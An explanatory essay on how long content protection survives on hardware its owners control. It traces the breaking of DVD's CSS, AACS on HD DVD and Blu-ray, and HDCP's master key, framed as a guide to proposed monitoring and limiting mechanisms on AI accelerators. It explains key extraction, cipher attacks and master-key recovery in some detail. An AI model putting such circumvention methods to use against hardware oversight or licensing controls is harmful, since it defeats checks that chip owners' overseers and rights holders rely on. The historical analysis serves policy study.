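# How long content protection lasts on hardware its owners control, and what that predicts for AI accelerators

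## Why is it hard to keep a secret from the person who owns the device?

Content protection is the set of technical measures that let a device play or run licensed material while stopping its owner from copying or altering it. Film studios use it on discs, console makers on games, and satellite broadcasters on television. It usually works by encrypting the material and attaching conditions to its use. *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the method for downloaded music and video. The seller encrypts the file and supplies a separate licence, which contains the file's key, encrypted under a key unique to the user, and a statement of what the user may do. The seller relies on the player program to enforce that statement.

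A disc player has to decrypt an encrypted film to show it, so the player must hold the key. Whoever buys the player therefore has the key too, inside a box they are free to open. Ordinarily, when two people exchange encrypted messages, both may read the text, and both want to keep it from a third party who sees only the scrambled version. With the film, the intended recipient is also the likely attacker. A stronger cipher doesn't help much, because the attacker can look for the key instead of trying to break the cipher.

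The same question now comes up for AI accelerators, the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. Researchers and legislators have proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions inside the chip that report, verify or limit how its owner uses it. The owner would have the chip in his own building, and a great deal of money or a national programme might well depend on his getting around the limit. Discs, consoles and PC processors offer about thirty years of experience with owners in that position.

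### The owner as attacker

Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, analyze this problem for smart cards, the plastic cards with a small chip that banks, phone companies and pay-TV firms issue to customers. They start with an ordinary computer, where one party controls the processor, storage, screen and keyboard, and take it apart until only a smart card is left. Each separation, which they call a split, adds a possible opponent. Because the card has no screen, its holder must trust the shop's terminal to show the true balance. Because the customer holds a card that carries the bank's data, the customer becomes a possible opponent of the bank, and a customer who can change the balance on a stored-value card can "effectively mint money".

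In their account, two features make it unusually hard to stop a cardholder from attacking the data owner. The card has to act as a secure perimeter with very little control over its surroundings, and even its power comes from outside. The attacker can also take the card into a laboratory, run any experiment he likes, and destroy a few cards to learn how they work. *Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) had already separated this case from the milder one that banks face. A service engineer could disable the alarms in a bank's security module on one visit and extract the keys on the next, but banks can make that risk acceptable by keeping the module in a watched room. A pay-TV subscriber has completely unsupervised access to many copies of the device.

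Schneier and Shostack had limited faith in tougher cards and better protocols. They preferred designs in which the customer doesn't hold data that someone else needs to protect from him. If a phone card holds only an account number and the phone company keeps the balance on its own computers, the customer has no balance to tamper with, though he may still try to guess or steal other people's numbers. The software industry has largely taken this approach. *Copyright and DRM* reports that the copy-protection problem went away once firms moved their programs to the cloud and sold subscriptions. A disc player or an offline console can't do the same, because it needs the secret on the device to work.

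They support their structural argument with a list of successful attacks, on pay-TV cards and mobile phone cards among others, but do not say how long any of those cards lasted. Schneier (2021) later put the conclusion more strongly in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*. After a hacking group claimed to have extracted keys from Sony's newest console, he wrote that he doubted a hack-proof computer was possible, especially one in the hackers' hands.

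At least one case fits that view poorly. *Tamper Resistance*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, describes the IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor that banks used in the early 2000s. Anderson and his students tried hard to break into it between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. They did get keys and PINs out through the banking software that ran on it, by sending a series of permitted commands that together leaked them. The 4758 was also a high-end product for banks, with a level of physical protection that no maker puts into a living-room disc player.

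### What is inside a protected device

A device key is a secret stored in one player, display or chip that lets it take part in a protection system. A master key is the secret from which the system's operator derives all the device keys. If a hobbyist extracts a device key from a player, the operator can revoke it, meaning that new discs or devices will not work with it. Revocation does not protect discs already in people's homes, and if several models share the key, it also cuts off honest owners. If the master key leaks, revocation becomes largely ineffective, because anyone can compute new device keys that the operator has not revoked.

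Hiding keys does not help if the owner can change the software around them. *Copyright and DRM* describes how hobbyists defeated copy protection on early PC programs. They used a debugger to find and remove every call to the protection routines, and competed to put the stripped version online as soon as possible after launch. The lasting defence was to put some critical part where the customer could not copy it. Anderson gives this history as one reason consoles and the iPhone run only signed code, meaning programs with a digital signature that the device can check.

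Whatever checks the signature must itself be checked, and this chain ends at the root of trust, the first code or key in a device, on which every later security check depends. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, gives as one definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Often this is the boot ROM, start-up code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip. In an iPhone, according to Apple's guide *Apple Platform Security*, the boot ROM contains the public key that the phone uses to verify the next program in the start-up sequence. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer can rewrite a boot ROM, so a mistake in it stays for the life of the chip.

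Some processors also have an enclave, a protected region that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Intel's SGX is an example. An enclave lets a film distributor or a cloud customer send secrets to a machine that somebody else controls. Before sending anything, the sender can ask for an attestation, a signed statement from the chip that it is genuine and runs particular software. But the signing key is inside the same chip, which the owner physically holds, and if he extracts the key he can sign false statements.

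The owner can try to extract the secret without reading the memory directly. Fault injection means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or reset line so that it skips or garbles an instruction, ideally the one that rejects an unsigned program. A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or shared hardware rather than through the intended output. If a chip's power draw varies slightly with the bits of the key it is processing, someone measuring the supply line may be able to work out the key. In 1999, Schneier and Shostack listed fault analysis, power analysis and timing analysis among the methods that had already succeeded against smart cards.

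Engineers mostly regard a "tamper-proof" casing as an aspiration, according to the reference entry *Tamper Evidence*, and talk about narrower techniques. Tamper evidence means leaving a visible trace of interference. *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* (Weingart, 1999) gives holographic seals and "bleeding" paint as examples. This helps only if somebody other than the attacker later inspects the device, and nobody inspects a games console in its owner's home. Tamper response means reacting to the interference, for instance by erasing keys.

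*Tamper Resistance* describes how attackers and designers of bank security modules responded to each other. Early modules cut the power to the key memory when someone opened the lid, so attackers cut through the casing instead. Designers added light and tilt sensors, then set the core in epoxy, and later surrounded it with fine wires or a conductive membrane, so that drilling would break a circuit and wipe the keys. Below about −20 °C, however, static memory keeps its contents for several seconds after the power goes, which might give an attacker time to freeze the module, cut through the barrier and read the memory chips. Temperature alarms guard against this, but they can also go off in aircraft holds, which can get as cold as −40 °C, and Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Banks may accept such failures, but a console maker seems unlikely to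 ship millions of units that might erase their keys on the way to the shop.

### Breaking one device and breaking all of them

An owner who breaks the protection on only his own player does the studio little harm. A class break does serious damage because, once found, it works on every device of the same kind with almost no extra effort. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) explains this with door locks. Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but a design flaw in an electronic hotel lock can let an attacker make a card that opens every door. If he publishes his software, people with no skill can do the same. Schneier compares picking individual locks to house fires and class breaks to floods, except that attackers, unlike floods, study the defences for weak points.

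An attacker may be able to search for a class break without the device. *Tamper Resistance* mentions two researchers who in 2019 attacked a commercial security module by feeding malformed input to the software emulator in the maker's development kit. They found a flaw there, confirmed it on a real module, and wrote code that could install any firmware and download all the module's secrets.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues, applied the idea to copyright in 2002. Its four authors worked at Microsoft, but the paper gives their own opinions. Their "darknet" is every channel through which people share copies, from floppy disks in a schoolyard to file-sharing networks. They assume that some fraction of users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying, that users will copy works if it is possible and interesting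 to do so, and that fast connections link users. If these assumptions hold, one expert can defeat a protection system by stripping the protection from one copy and supplying everybody else.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" (2002) sorts protection systems by whether breaking one unit helps to break others. A system is BOBE-weak ("break-once, break everywhere") if a break on one unit also works on every other unit of its class, and BOBE-strong if the knowledge gained from one unit is useless elsewhere. According to the paper, most commercial systems had exploits that worked across units. The better-known slogan "break once, run everywhere" (BORE) appears in a mailing-list argument from the same year about Palladium, Microsoft's planned secure environment for PCs. Biddle (2002) said there that Palladium resisted BORE attacks wherever a unique key protected a unique secret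 on each machine, because a hack on one machine would reveal nothing about another. He granted that using it to guard secrets common to many machines would weaken this resistance. Wagner (2002) answered that it depends on the application. If a record company stores a song in Palladium's vault, someone who extracts it from any one machine can spread it around the world, even if the keys on all the other machines are safe.

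Wagner seems clearly right about songs and films, but his point is weaker when the protection covers how the machine itself behaves. Each console that refuses unsigned programs has to be defeated separately, so a thousand people who want to play copied games need a thousand altered consoles. Giving each unit its own keys can then make a real difference, provided that no class break makes the alterations trivial.

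The darknet paper limits its argument to mass-market goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous buyers, and excludes military, industrial and personal secrets. The argument also depends on how easily copies spread. According to the paper, even a BOBE-weak ("break once, break everywhere") system is highly effective if people share only within isolated groups of friends.

### Time to compromise

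Biddle and colleagues wrote that existing systems typically gave protection for "months to years", but they cast doubt on this figure because most of the protected material had been of little interest and was available unprotected anyway. A few years earlier, Schneier had argued in *Attack Trees* (1999) that the word "security" has no meaning until one asks from whom, and for how long.

In 1991, IBM proposed a scale of attackers that runs from clever outsiders through knowledgeable insiders to funded organisations with teams of specialists. Anderson considers it a bit dated, because outsiders can now rent the equipment that once set the funded organisations apart. How long a device's protection lasts therefore depends on its attackers as well as its design, and attackers get better equipped while the device stays the same.

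On "for how long", time to compromise is the time from a product's first retail sale to the first public break of its protection. That still leaves open what counts as a break, and three dates are worth recording for each product:

- The first public demonstration, when someone shows in a talk, a paper or a video that the protection fails.
- The first tool others could use, such as a program or a modification kit that lets people without the discoverer's skill repeat the break.
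- The first break the maker could not undo on devices already sold, typically a flaw in the boot ROM or a leaked master key.

A device's protection can fail in several ways, years apart. Suppose a console goes on sale in 2010. In 2012 a university group reads out its keys with laboratory equipment. In 2014 a downloadable program appears that exploits a software bug, and the maker patches the bug within weeks. In 2018 somebody finds a flaw in the boot ROM. The console held out for two, four or eight years, depending on which event one counts. The 2012 break matters most to a studio that fears a single leaked copy of a film, and the 2014 one to a publisher losing sales to casual copying. The 2018 flaw matters to anyone who depends on machines already in the field and can't recall them. The order can also differ. If a master key appears on a public website, all three dates may fall in the same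 week, whereas a boot ROM flaw may be found first, long before anyone releases a convenient tool. An announcement may also be weak evidence of a break. A reader commenting on Schneier's 2021 post pointed out that the group claiming to have the PlayStation 5 keys had published no details of its hack.

The time from first sale to first public break is an imperfect measure of how long protection lasts, whichever dates are used. Pirates who sell cloned cards and intelligence agencies have good reason to keep a break secret, so the protection may have stopped working against the people who mattered long before the recorded date. The measure also includes any time when nobody was trying to break the protection. Biddle and colleagues observed that DVD encryption was broken very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections made it practical to share films, which suggests that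 it had lasted until then partly because of lack of interest. If nobody has publicly broken a product, only its minimum lifetime is known, which statisticians call a censored record. A long one may mean that the engineering was good, or that hardly anybody wanted what was inside.

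## How were DVD and Blu-ray encryption broken, and did replaceable keys help?

The film studios began selling DVDs in the United States in early 1997 and scrambled nearly all of them with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which Matsushita and Toshiba had offered them the year before. In *Copyright and DRM*, Ross Anderson writes that Hollywood would not release first-class films without copy protection, that the argument delayed the launch, and that CSS was added at the last minute. Specialists knew CSS was vulnerable when DVDs went on sale, but nobody publicly broke it until the autumn of 1999.

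HD DVD and Blu-ray, the rival high-definition disc formats launched in 2006, used a successor to DVD's encryption called the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Its designers expected some players to leak their keys, so they built the system around revoking those keys, an approach that was tested over the next few years.

### The keys on a DVD

CSS protects a film with a chain of keys. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes the scheme, which the programmer Frank Stevenson worked out from anonymously posted source code without reading the official documents. The manufacturer builds a small set of player keys into each player. Every disc carries 409 copies of its disc key, each encrypted under a different player key. The player tries its own keys on the matching copies until one yields the disc key. To check each result, it uses five more bytes on the disc,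 which hold the disc key encrypted under itself. The result is correct if it decrypts those bytes into itself.

The disc key then unlocks the film's title key. The player combines the title key with a few unencrypted bytes at the start of each 2,048-byte sector to get the key for that sector. Either the disc key or the title key is therefore enough to decrypt the whole film.

Each key is 40 bits long, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, keys. The designers chose this length to stay within US export rules. It was short enough for a determined person to try every key, and Stevenson heard by email that people had done so before he published. The cipher was also much weaker than its key length suggests.

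### One leaked key and then all of them

In late September 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by pseudonym reverse-engineered a licensed DVD player and recovered the CSS algorithm and keys. They wrote DeCSS, a Windows program that decrypted a disc and let the user save the film to a hard drive. Johansen put it on his website in October, late in the month according to UC San Diego's *Cryptography in Home Entertainment*. The licensing body had refused licences to Linux developers, and Johansen said he wanted to play DVDs on Linux. The judge in the later US lawsuit had doubts about this motive because DeCSS ran only on Windows.

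The DVD consortium required companies that wrote software players to obfuscate the code, which means making it hard to follow. Anderson recounts in *Copyright and DRM* that Intel built a tool for this purpose and paid his group at Cambridge to spend two weeks attacking a prototype player. They got about halfway, and Intel told its customers that Cambridge couldn't break it. Johansen later spent a month on the code and broke it. Anderson concludes that a failed two-week attack doesn't show whether code can withstand a longer one.

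Stevenson then found that the stolen keys were hardly necessary. The CSS cipher runs two shift registers, strings of bits that move along one place at a time while a simple rule supplies the next bit. Two bytes of the key fill one register and three fill the other, and the cipher adds the registers' outputs to make each byte of the scrambling stream.

An attacker who can guess six bytes of the film data can work out the matching six bytes of that stream. He guesses the 16 key bits in the shorter register and runs it forward for three bytes. Subtracting these from the first three known bytes gives him three bytes from the longer register, which is enough to fix its whole state. He then runs both registers for three more bytes and compares the result with the rest of the known stream. If they differ, he tries another guess, up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, guesses in all. This is why Anderson puts the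 effective key length at 16 bits.

The keys on the disc have an extra scrambling step on top of the cipher. Stevenson (1999) reported in *More on CSS*, an email to a cryptography list, that he could undo this step with 2⁸, or 256, guesses. Someone with one working player key can decrypt the five-byte disc key. Each of the other slots on the disc holds the same disc key encrypted with a different player key, so he can use the encrypted and plain versions to work out another player key from each slot. Stevenson wrote that a "deluge" of player keys followed soon after he posted the method.

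His last attack needed no player keys. It recovered the disc key from the five check bytes in about 2²⁵ (34 million) steps, using a large table in memory. This took less than 18 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary home computer of the time. The same machine would have needed about a week to try all 2⁴⁰ keys if each step had taken as long.

In principle, the licensor could have revoked a leaked player key by leaving its slot empty on new discs, but every player in the model group that shared the key would then have been unable to play those discs. Before Stevenson's attack, revocation might still have hindered copiers. He testified at the DeCSS trial in July 2000 that the Linux developers had lacked enough player keys to decrypt every film until his attack supplied them, as EFF's *Transcript of Trial* (2000) records. After the attack, anybody could recompute a player key from a new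 disc, or skip player keys and attack the check bytes directly. The licensor could not remove the check bytes because the players already in people's homes relied on them.

Stevenson concluded that the DVD encryption scheme would fail even if every player kept its keys safe in hardware. The studios then won injunctions against people who posted DeCSS, but the injunctions only spread it further. They also persuaded Norway to prosecute Johansen, whom the courts finally acquitted in 2003. DVDs still sold well. Anderson reports that by 2008, nine years after the protection had stopped working, Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales.

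### How AACS excludes a player

AACS replaced the weak cipher with AES, the standard public cipher, using 128-bit keys, and its designers published the specification. They relied on a tree of keys to recover from a break. An example with eight players shows how the tree works.

Eight players are grouped into four pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), the pairs into two groups of four, and the two groups into a single tree. In the simplest version, the licensor assigns a key to each player, each pair, each group and the whole tree, and each player holds the keys of everything it belongs to. Player 3, for example, holds its own key and the keys of the pair 3–4, the group 1–4 and the whole tree.

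Each disc carries a secret called the media key, which is needed to decrypt the film. As long as the licensor trusts all eight players, it can encrypt the media key once, under the key for the whole tree. If a hacker publishes player 3's four keys, they can no longer protect anything. The licensor then encrypts the media key on new discs three times: under the key for players 5–8, the key for the pair 1–2, and player 4's own key. Every player except player 3 holds one of these. Eurocrypt, a European pay-TV system, used a similar tree to cut off pirated cards, and Anderson says its operator could change the master key for ten million customers with fewer than fifty messages.

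AACS uses a more compact version, in which each key stands for a group of players that leaves some out, such as "players 1 to 4 except 3". The specification calls these processing keys. Each player has too many to store, so it stores a smaller set of device keys and computes the processing keys from them with a one-way function. The function can be used to go down the tree, from a branch to the smaller branches and players below it, but not up.

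For the whole tree of eight, player 1 receives device keys for the branches it is not on, which are player 2, the pair 3–4 and the group 5–8. From the device key for the pair 3–4, it can compute "everyone except 3". Player 3 receives device keys for player 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8, so it can compute "everyone except 1" or "everyone except 6", but not "everyone except 3". Each player gets three device keys for the whole tree, two for its group of four and one for its pair, six in all.

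A disc's media key block is its list of encrypted copies of the media key. Every processing key must exclude at least one place in the tree, so the licensor leaves one unassigned, say place 8. The block on the earliest discs has a single entry, for "everyone except 8", which all seven real players can open. When player 3's keys leak, the licensor presses new discs whose block has two entries, "players 1 to 4 except 3" and "players 5 to 8 except 8". Players 1, 2 and 4 can open the first entry, and players 5, 6 and 7 can open the second. Player 3 can open neither, but it still plays every older disc.

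A player that has the media key combines it with the volume ID, a serial number that ordinary disc burners can't reproduce, and uses the result to decrypt the title keys.

The real tree was much bigger. In *AACS*, a February 2007 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that each player held a few hundred device keys, from which it could compute a few billion processing keys. A reader gave the arithmetic in a comment. The licensor filled separate subtrees of 22 levels each, so a player needed 22 × 23 / 2 = 253 device keys, and there were 512 subtrees. (The same formula gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 for the three levels of the small tree.) An early disc therefore listed 512 processing keys, and each player could compute exactly one of them.

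AACS also had features for traitor tracing, which means finding out which player's keys a pirate is using. The main one, sequence keys, let a studio encrypt several versions of short stretches of a film, and each player could decrypt only one version of each stretch. The licensor could then narrow down which player was used from the versions in a pirated copy. Felten had not seen any discs that used sequence keys.

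### From eight days' work to a key for every disc

HD DVD films went on sale on 18 April 2006, and Blu-ray followed later that year. On 26 December 2006, 252 days after the first HD DVD films went on sale, someone calling himself muslix64 posted a program named BackupHDDVD on Doom9, a forum for video hobbyists. According to TechNewsWorld's *HD DVD, Blu-ray Cracks Confirmed*, he had bought an HD DVD drive for his PC and a film, but his player software would not play it. He read the published specification and expected the work to take four weeks full-time, but finished in about eight days.

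He found the title key in his player program's memory, so he didn't need to attack AES. According to a reader of Schneier's blog who was summarizing a podcast, he took a snapshot of the player's memory and tried the bytes at each position in turn as the key until a piece of video decrypted properly. Commenters argued about whether better programming would have stopped him. One pointed out that a player could scatter the pieces of the key around memory, which would defeat this search. Another replied that the program still has to put the key together to use it, and a debugger can stop the program at that moment. Both seem right, so scattering the key would have slowed the next attacker, perhaps by a lot.

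BackupHDDVD came without keys, so users had to find each film's key themselves or get it from someone else. According to Stanford's *History*, a student account of the episode, the first title keys appeared online on 13 January 2007, and a copy of *Serenity* was on a file-sharing site the same day. By 26 January, muslix64 had cracked Blu-ray too (Schneier, 2007, *Blu-ray Cracked*).

Then on 11 February another Doom9 member, arnezami, announced "Processing Key found!!!" (Doom9's Forum, 2007). He had found it in a dump of a player's memory. This key corresponds to the one for "everyone except 8" in the small tree. Every disc on sale listed the same 512 processing keys, so this one key could decrypt all of them. Felten pointed out that the licensor could easily have put different sets on different discs. Arnezami would then have had to extract and publish many keys, which would have revealed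 more about which player he was using. The one key he leaked narrowed the source to one in every 512 players.

Some readers objected that processing keys are meant for distributing the media key, not for tracing, and one asked why tracing was needed when all the hackers used the same two software players. Felten answered that the original paper on the tree scheme did describe its value for tracing. Varying the keys would probably have gained the licensor only a couple of weeks, because a device key lets its holder compute processing keys, and around 24 February another Doom9 member reported a device key from the program WinDVD 8, according to Engadget's *AACS cracked again*.

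By then, people without any technical skill could copy discs too. SlySoft, a company in Antigua, released AnyDVD HD on 19 February, and its announcement, *SlySoft Releases AnyDVD HD, Cracks HD DVD AACS Protection* (2007), promised copies in "a few simple clicks". A SlySoft developer claimed in the announcement that the company's method had little in common with the keys hobbyists were finding.

### What each revocation bought

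Schneier (2006) had said from the start, in *AACS Cracked?*, that the interesting question was whether the recovery system would work. He explained that the licensor revokes a cracked player's keys through newly pressed discs, so keeping the player offline would not protect it.

The licensor, AACS LA, needed more than three months to revoke the cracked keys. Microsoft's Richard Doherty said in *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* that AACS had the technical means to revoke keys overnight. But the contract entitled player makers to ninety days' notice before the licensor blacklisted their keys, so that they could update their products, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007). Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) observed that skipping the notice would have disabled the programs of law-abiding customers.

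On 6 April the software company Corel issued a new version of WinDVD with fresh keys, and on 16 April AACS LA announced that it had expired the old ones. AACS LA presented this to consumers as a simple online refresh. But the digital-rights group EFF quoted the *LA Times* reporter Jon Healey, who called revoking software "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone who used WinDVD or PowerDVD, whether or not they copied films.

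The first discs with version 3 of the media key block went on sale on 22 May 2007, 100 days after arnezami's post. Customers who got them early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked, as intended. But SlySoft had already released a test version of AnyDVD HD that copied the new discs, and it had worked on an early-shipped copy of *The Matrix Trilogy*. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported this on 17 May, five days before the discs went on sale. On 23 May, one day after they went on sale, somebody posted the new processing key in a comment on Felten's blog, and by 30 May it was on Doom9 too, as Boing Boing's *New AACS processing key leaks onto the net* (2007) reported.

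Users' posts from the following two years give a rough record of later rounds. The dates are when people reported a disc or a break, so they may be off by some days.

| Media key block | First discs | Break | Type of break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 18 April 2006 | 11 February 2007 | published key | 299 days |
| Version 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | SlySoft's program | 5 days before sale |
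| Version 3 | 22 May 2007 | 23 May 2007 | published key | 1 day |
| Version 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | SlySoft's program | 5 days |
| Version 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | SlySoft's program | same day |
| Version 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | published key | about 198 days |
| Version 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | forum member's decryption | 179 days |

The table omits the version 4 block, used on discs such as the US release of *Transformers*, because its first sale date is uncertain. SlySoft had bypassed it by 30 October 2007 and boasted that people had expected it to be "unbreakable", according to CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection*.

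In the later rows, the wait for a free key grew from one day to six months, probably because hackers had learned to keep quiet rather than because AACS had become stronger. When they published a key, they showed the licensor what to revoke next. HITB's *Latest AACS Processing Key released* (2007), a report on a security news site, already described a community that had once posted its methods openly and now kept them to itself. A later thread on Doom9's Forum concerned a free decryption tool that stalled on version 4 discs because nobody had published a key for them. The tool's developer recalled people saying that they would release one. Meanwhile, anyone willing to pay SlySoft seems to have waited days at most in the rounds where a date exists.

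Revocation did cause real trouble for people who used free software. In a bug report to the Linux distribution Gentoo, a user complained that the supplied key file stopped at version 10 and so could not open recent discs, while an updated file on another website went up to version 25. A patient owner could find that file. The studios probably gained little, since a single AnyDVD customer was enough to put a new film on the file-sharing networks.

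Blu-ray had a further layer, BD+, which HD DVD lacked. Each licensed player contains a small virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs a program carried on the BD+ disc. The program can check whether the player looks genuine and repair parts of the picture data that the studio deliberately damaged, so a copy made without running it will not play properly. A studio could therefore change its defence with each film, without waiting for the licensor to revoke anything. The first BD+ discs appeared in October 2007, and about five months later, in March 2008, SlySoft announced that AnyDVD HD could copy them. The studios changed the programs on later discs, so SlySoft had to do more work for each new version, which sometimes delayed it by weeks. BD+ still had the same basic weakness as the obfuscated DVD players, because owners can study programs that run on their own machines.

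### Did AACS fail, or only its players?

In January 2007 AACS LA confirmed that title keys were on public websites but said this "does not represent an attack on the AACS system itself". It blamed player makers who had not followed the robustness rules in their licences. muslix64 replied that players are part of the system, and that someone will always be able to extract keys from them even if they become more secure. TechNewsWorld reported both statements.

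The licensor had a point. Nobody broke AES or the mathematics of the tree. The hobbyists took their keys from the memory of player programs, and revoked keys stopped working on new discs. Overall, this was a much better result than CSS achieved. AACS LA had also written rules that looked sensible, but at least one player maker apparently followed them badly.

But leaky players were expected, which weakens this defence. The media key block was meant to recover from them, so AACS should have coped with a bad player without losing every disc on the market. The losses were so large partly because of choices only the licensor could make. It allowed films to play on ordinary PCs, put the same processing keys on every disc, and agreed to ninety days' notice. Player makers also had mixed motives. Anderson says that with region coding, which tied DVDs to one part of the world, every DVD vendor wanted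 the second most insecure player on the market, because customers liked players they could unlock and nobody wanted to be the firm Hollywood was angry with.

The version 3 discs test the claim that sloppy players were the whole problem. By then the PC programs had new keys and better protection, yet the new key still came out within a day. The finder did not explain how he got it, so it may have come from a different, unrepaired player. Even so, the licensor would have needed every licensed player to be secure, and it could not know whether they were before a key leaked.

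AACS LA also sent hundreds of legal threats to websites that published the February key. The threats backfired, and within days more than a million pages had the key. When the news site Digg removed links to it, users flooded the site with new ones until management gave in. Felten wrote in Freedom to Tinker's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* that AACS LA was meanwhile telling everyone that publishing the key was no real threat to AACS. He partly agreed, since there were easier ways to get the same films. He also thought the letters made little sense, because if the studios couldn't stop people from sharing enormous film files, they had no hope of stopping a sixteen-byte number.

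Attackers got the secrets of both CSS and AACS through software running on a PC, where the owner can read any part of memory. This was easier than attacking a standalone player, so these cases don't show how long the keys inside one would have survived a serious attempt. They are therefore weak evidence about chips that are meant to resist their owners. A commenter on Schneier's blog guessed in January 2007 that extracting keys from the PlayStation 3 or the Xbox 360's disc drive would be fatal, because the licensor could hardly revoke such popular machines.

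The attacks did involve one piece of hardware, the Xbox's HD DVD drive. *HD DVD, Blu-ray protection in question after attacks* describes how hackers used it in April 2007 to read a disc's volume ID. They still needed a processing key from elsewhere, and a disc drive has far less protection than a security chip. AACS version 2, the licensor's successor scheme for 4K discs, still allowed PC playback but moved the secrets into Intel's SGX enclaves.

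### The three dates

The public demonstration that CSS, the DVD encryption system, could be broken and the first tool for breaking it both came in October 1999, when the algorithm appeared on a mailing list and Johansen released DeCSS. By 30 October, Stevenson had described his attack on the check bytes, which later discs could not block without also locking out the players already sold.

The breaking of AACS is harder to date. BackupHDDVD needed keys that most people couldn't find themselves, so AnyDVD HD is the better choice for the first usable tool, although keys for individual films were circulating from mid-January. No single date clearly marks a permanent break. The February processing key permanently unlocked every disc sold until then, but the licensor could still block it on new discs, and no leak of an AACS master key is publicly known.

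| | CSS (DVD) | AACS version 1 (HD DVD and Blu-ray) |
|---|---|---|
| First retail sale | early 1997 (US) | 18 April 2006 (HD DVD) |
| First public demonstration | October 1999, a little over two and a half years | 26 December 2006, 252 days |
| First tool others could use | October 1999 (DeCSS) | 19 February 2007 (AnyDVD HD), 307 days |
| First break the maker could not undo | by 30 October 1999 | 11 February 2007 for discs already sold, 299 days; none known for the system as a whole |

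## How did HDCP's master key become public, and what followed?

AACS encrypts a film on the disc, but the player has to decrypt it before sending the picture down a cable to a screen. If the video on the cable were unencrypted, anyone with the right recorder could copy it perfectly. Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to encrypt this signal, and released version 1.0 in February 2000. An Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection, LLC (DCP), licenses HDCP to manufacturers and issues the keys that go into their products.

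HDCP also lets a player check that the screen has valid keys before sending any video. Only licensed makers can get keys, and they promise not to build devices that copy the video, so the player is in effect checking that the screen's maker has signed a contract.

### How a player and a screen agree on a key

DCP gives every version 1 device a public selector and forty private keys. The selector is a string of 40 bits, exactly twenty of them ones, and each private key is a 56-bit number. When someone connects a player to a television, the two devices exchange selectors in the open. Each device then adds together its own private keys from the positions where the other's selector has a one. The addition is modulo 2⁵⁶, so any carry beyond 56 bits is dropped.

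The two devices add different numbers but get the same total, which they use as their shared key. The player then sends a random number and compares the television's 16-bit reply with its own calculation. It also checks whether the television's selector is on a list of revoked selectors, which the licensor updates through new discs.

The totals agree because DCP computes all the private keys from one secret 40-by-40 table of numbers, the master key. A player's private keys are the sum of the twenty rows its selector picks out, and a television's are the sum of twenty columns. In the textbook version of the method, which the Swedish cryptographer Rolf Blom proposed in the early 1980s, the table is symmetric, so rows and columns are interchangeable. The table that appeared in 2010 is not symmetric, so players and televisions need separate rules.

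A two-by-two table is enough to show how this works and how it fails. All sums here keep only their last digit.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose a player has the selector 11. The licensor adds both rows, 3 + 6 and 8 + 5, keeps the last digit of each sum, and gives the player the private keys 9 and 3. A television with the selector 01 gets column 2, so its private keys are 8 and 5. When they connect, the player receives 01 and uses its second key, which is 3. The television receives 11 and adds both of its keys, and the last digit of 8 + 5 = 13 is also 3. The results match because both devices have added the entries where the player's rows cross the television's columns, in a different order. In the real system there are 20 × 20 = 400 such entries.

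If an attacker opens this player and finds 9 and 3, he can't work out the table from those keys alone. But if he then opens a second player, with the selector 10, he finds row 1, which is 3 and 8. Subtracting these from the first player's keys gives 9 − 3 = 6 and 3 − 8 = −5, which wraps round to 5. That is row 2, so he now has the whole table. He can compute the keys of the television, which he has never opened, and of every other device the licensor will ever approve.

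The table has forty rows, so an attacker needs to open about forty players. Each one gives him one equation for every column, and forty equations are generally enough to find the forty unknown numbers in a column.

### A flaw that anyone could read about in 2001

Scott Crosby, then at Carnegie Mellon University, posted a first note on 9 May 2001. In *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses*, Crosby (2001) explained that he felt unqualified to judge the cryptography, so he looked at other parts that seemed breakable, starting with the handshake. Keith Irwin found the same attack independently that summer. In August the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson spoke about his own findings at a hacker conference and said in an interview that an experienced IT person could recover the master key in about two weeks. IT World Canada (2001) reported that he would not publish them because he feared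 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 US law against circumventing copy protection. An Intel spokesman replied that the company had received several claims of a break and none had held up, according to Downes.ca's *Video Crypto Standard Cracked?* (2001).

Crosby, Ian Goldberg, Robert Johnson, Dawn Song and David Wagner published the full analysis in November, in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. The HDCP specification did not describe how DCP generated its keys. They proved that if the two totals must always agree, a 40 by 40 table can reproduce the results of whatever procedure DCP follows, and linear algebra can recover a working copy of that table.

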